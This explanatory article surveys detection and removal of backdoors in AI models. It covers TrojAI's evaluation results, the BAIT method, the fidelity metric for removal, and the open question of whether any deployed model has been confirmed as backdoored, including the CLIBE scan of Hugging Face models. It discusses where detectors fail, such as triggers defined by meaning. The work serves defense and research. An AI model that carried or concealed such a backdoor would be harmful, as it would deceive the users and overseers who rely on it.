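The US programme TrojAI gave defenders a harder test, because NIST scored their detection programs on models they couldn't see. Research teams submitted the programs, and NIST ran them without the teams' help. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a buyer who receives a finished model and has no control over its training. Over the programme, NIST's test team and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

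The defenders didn't know the triggers in the hidden models, but they could learn from other models labeled as clean or backdoored. The first round supplied 1,000 labeled models. Some later rounds supplied only one clean and one backdoored model, which is closer to a real buyer's position.

The main score was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The most successful method, trigger inversion, reconstructs a likely trigger from the model. Its best score was 0.91 in the first round of image classifiers and 0.96 in a round of object detectors, but only 0.71 on models for detecting malicious network traffic. Analysing the weights directly was faster but worked less well on large models.

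In an April 2024 round on language models, several detectors scored a perfect 1.00. One of them, BAIT, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a planted answer and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the continuation. This can expose a backdoor that always produces the same sentence, but a backdoor that inserts a different flaw into each program has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

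The perfect scores came from only 12 test models, and each planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the top four detectors on another 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

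The even split between clean and backdoored models also makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Nine out of ten alarms are correct when half the models have backdoors, but fewer than one in 100 is correct when only one model in 1,000 has one. Reese and colleagues also found that natural backdoors in clean models caused false alarms throughout the programme.

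Removing a backdoor was harder than detecting one. TrojAI scored removal methods by multiplying the share of attack success they eliminated by the share of the model's ordinary ability they preserved:

$$\text{fidelity}\;=\;\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{ability}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ability}_{\text{before}}}$$

For language models, ability was measured by the score on the MMLU exam. A method that halved attack success without reducing ability would score 0.5, and the best entry on the leaderboard reproduced in the report scored 0.52.

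Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors is still an unsolved problem and that today's largest language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The perfect scores are consistent with this conclusion because they came from models with fixed phrases as triggers and payloads. The programme tested models with up to 9 billion parameters and did not test AI agents.

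### Has anyone confirmed a backdoor in a deployed model?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that no backdoor attack on a production model was publicly known. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They had also run TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. To confirm an attack, investigators would need a trigger that works repeatedly and evidence that somebody planted it.

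Related cases include malware in model files and insiders who interfered with AI systems. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers showed that a misleading name could trick people into downloading a tampered language model. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that some had encountered poisoning, but poisoning doesn't necessarily involve a trigger.

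The closest candidate for a real backdoor in a publicly shared model comes from *CLIBE* (2024), which presents a detector for backdoors in language models. The researchers scanned 49 Hugging Face models that each had more than 100 downloads a month, and the detector flagged three. Two of these made few mistakes when tested with likely triggers. The third, a model for recognising toxic comments, had more than 190,000 downloads in a month. The researchers suspected that it had a backdoor triggered by how predictable the text is. They told Hugging Face, which thanked them and suggested that they discuss the model on its forum.

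A toxicity classifier's mistakes on oddly worded text may raise suspicion of a backdoor, but they don't confirm an attack. The classifier could also make them because its training data contained little such text. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the training data or a record of how the publisher made the model.

### Are attacks rare, or do they go unseen?

Attackers may have little reason to use backdoors. A malicious package can steal passwords as soon as someone installs it, whereas a data poisoner may wait months to learn whether the poison worked. Adversarial patches are often an easier way to fool an image classifier. Many companies also keep outsiders from accessing their training data.

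A successful backdoor would be hard to notice, and a company might dismiss a single harmful output as an ordinary mistake. Some backdoors may also have triggers that nobody has used yet. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers centred on 50 on a scale of 1 to 100 and were too uninformative to use.

A scan of randomly chosen models would help to separate the two explanations, provided the scanners knew how often their detector misses a backdoor. They could find out by secretly adding some backdoored models of their own. If a detector catches a share $s$ of backdoors and finds none in $n$ models, the share of models with backdoors is, with 95% confidence, below about

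$$\frac{3}{n\,s}$$

Suppose all three models that *CLIBE* flagged were harmless and the detector catches 90% of backdoors. Even if the 49 models had been a random sample, up to 7% of such models could still have backdoors. To lower that limit to 0.1%, researchers would have to scan about 3,300 models and find no backdoors.

The existing scans are therefore weak evidence that simple backdoors are uncommon in popular public models. They provide almost no evidence about triggers defined by meaning, which detectors often miss, or about commercial models whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Better evidence about those commercial models would have to come from the companies that own them. The companies could investigate unexplained failures as possible attacks and publish how many they investigated, what they found, and whether they checked the data, code and weights. If many thorough investigations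 found only ordinary faults, that would suggest that attacks are rare, but a lack of confirmed cases is very weak evidence of this when companies seldom investigate.
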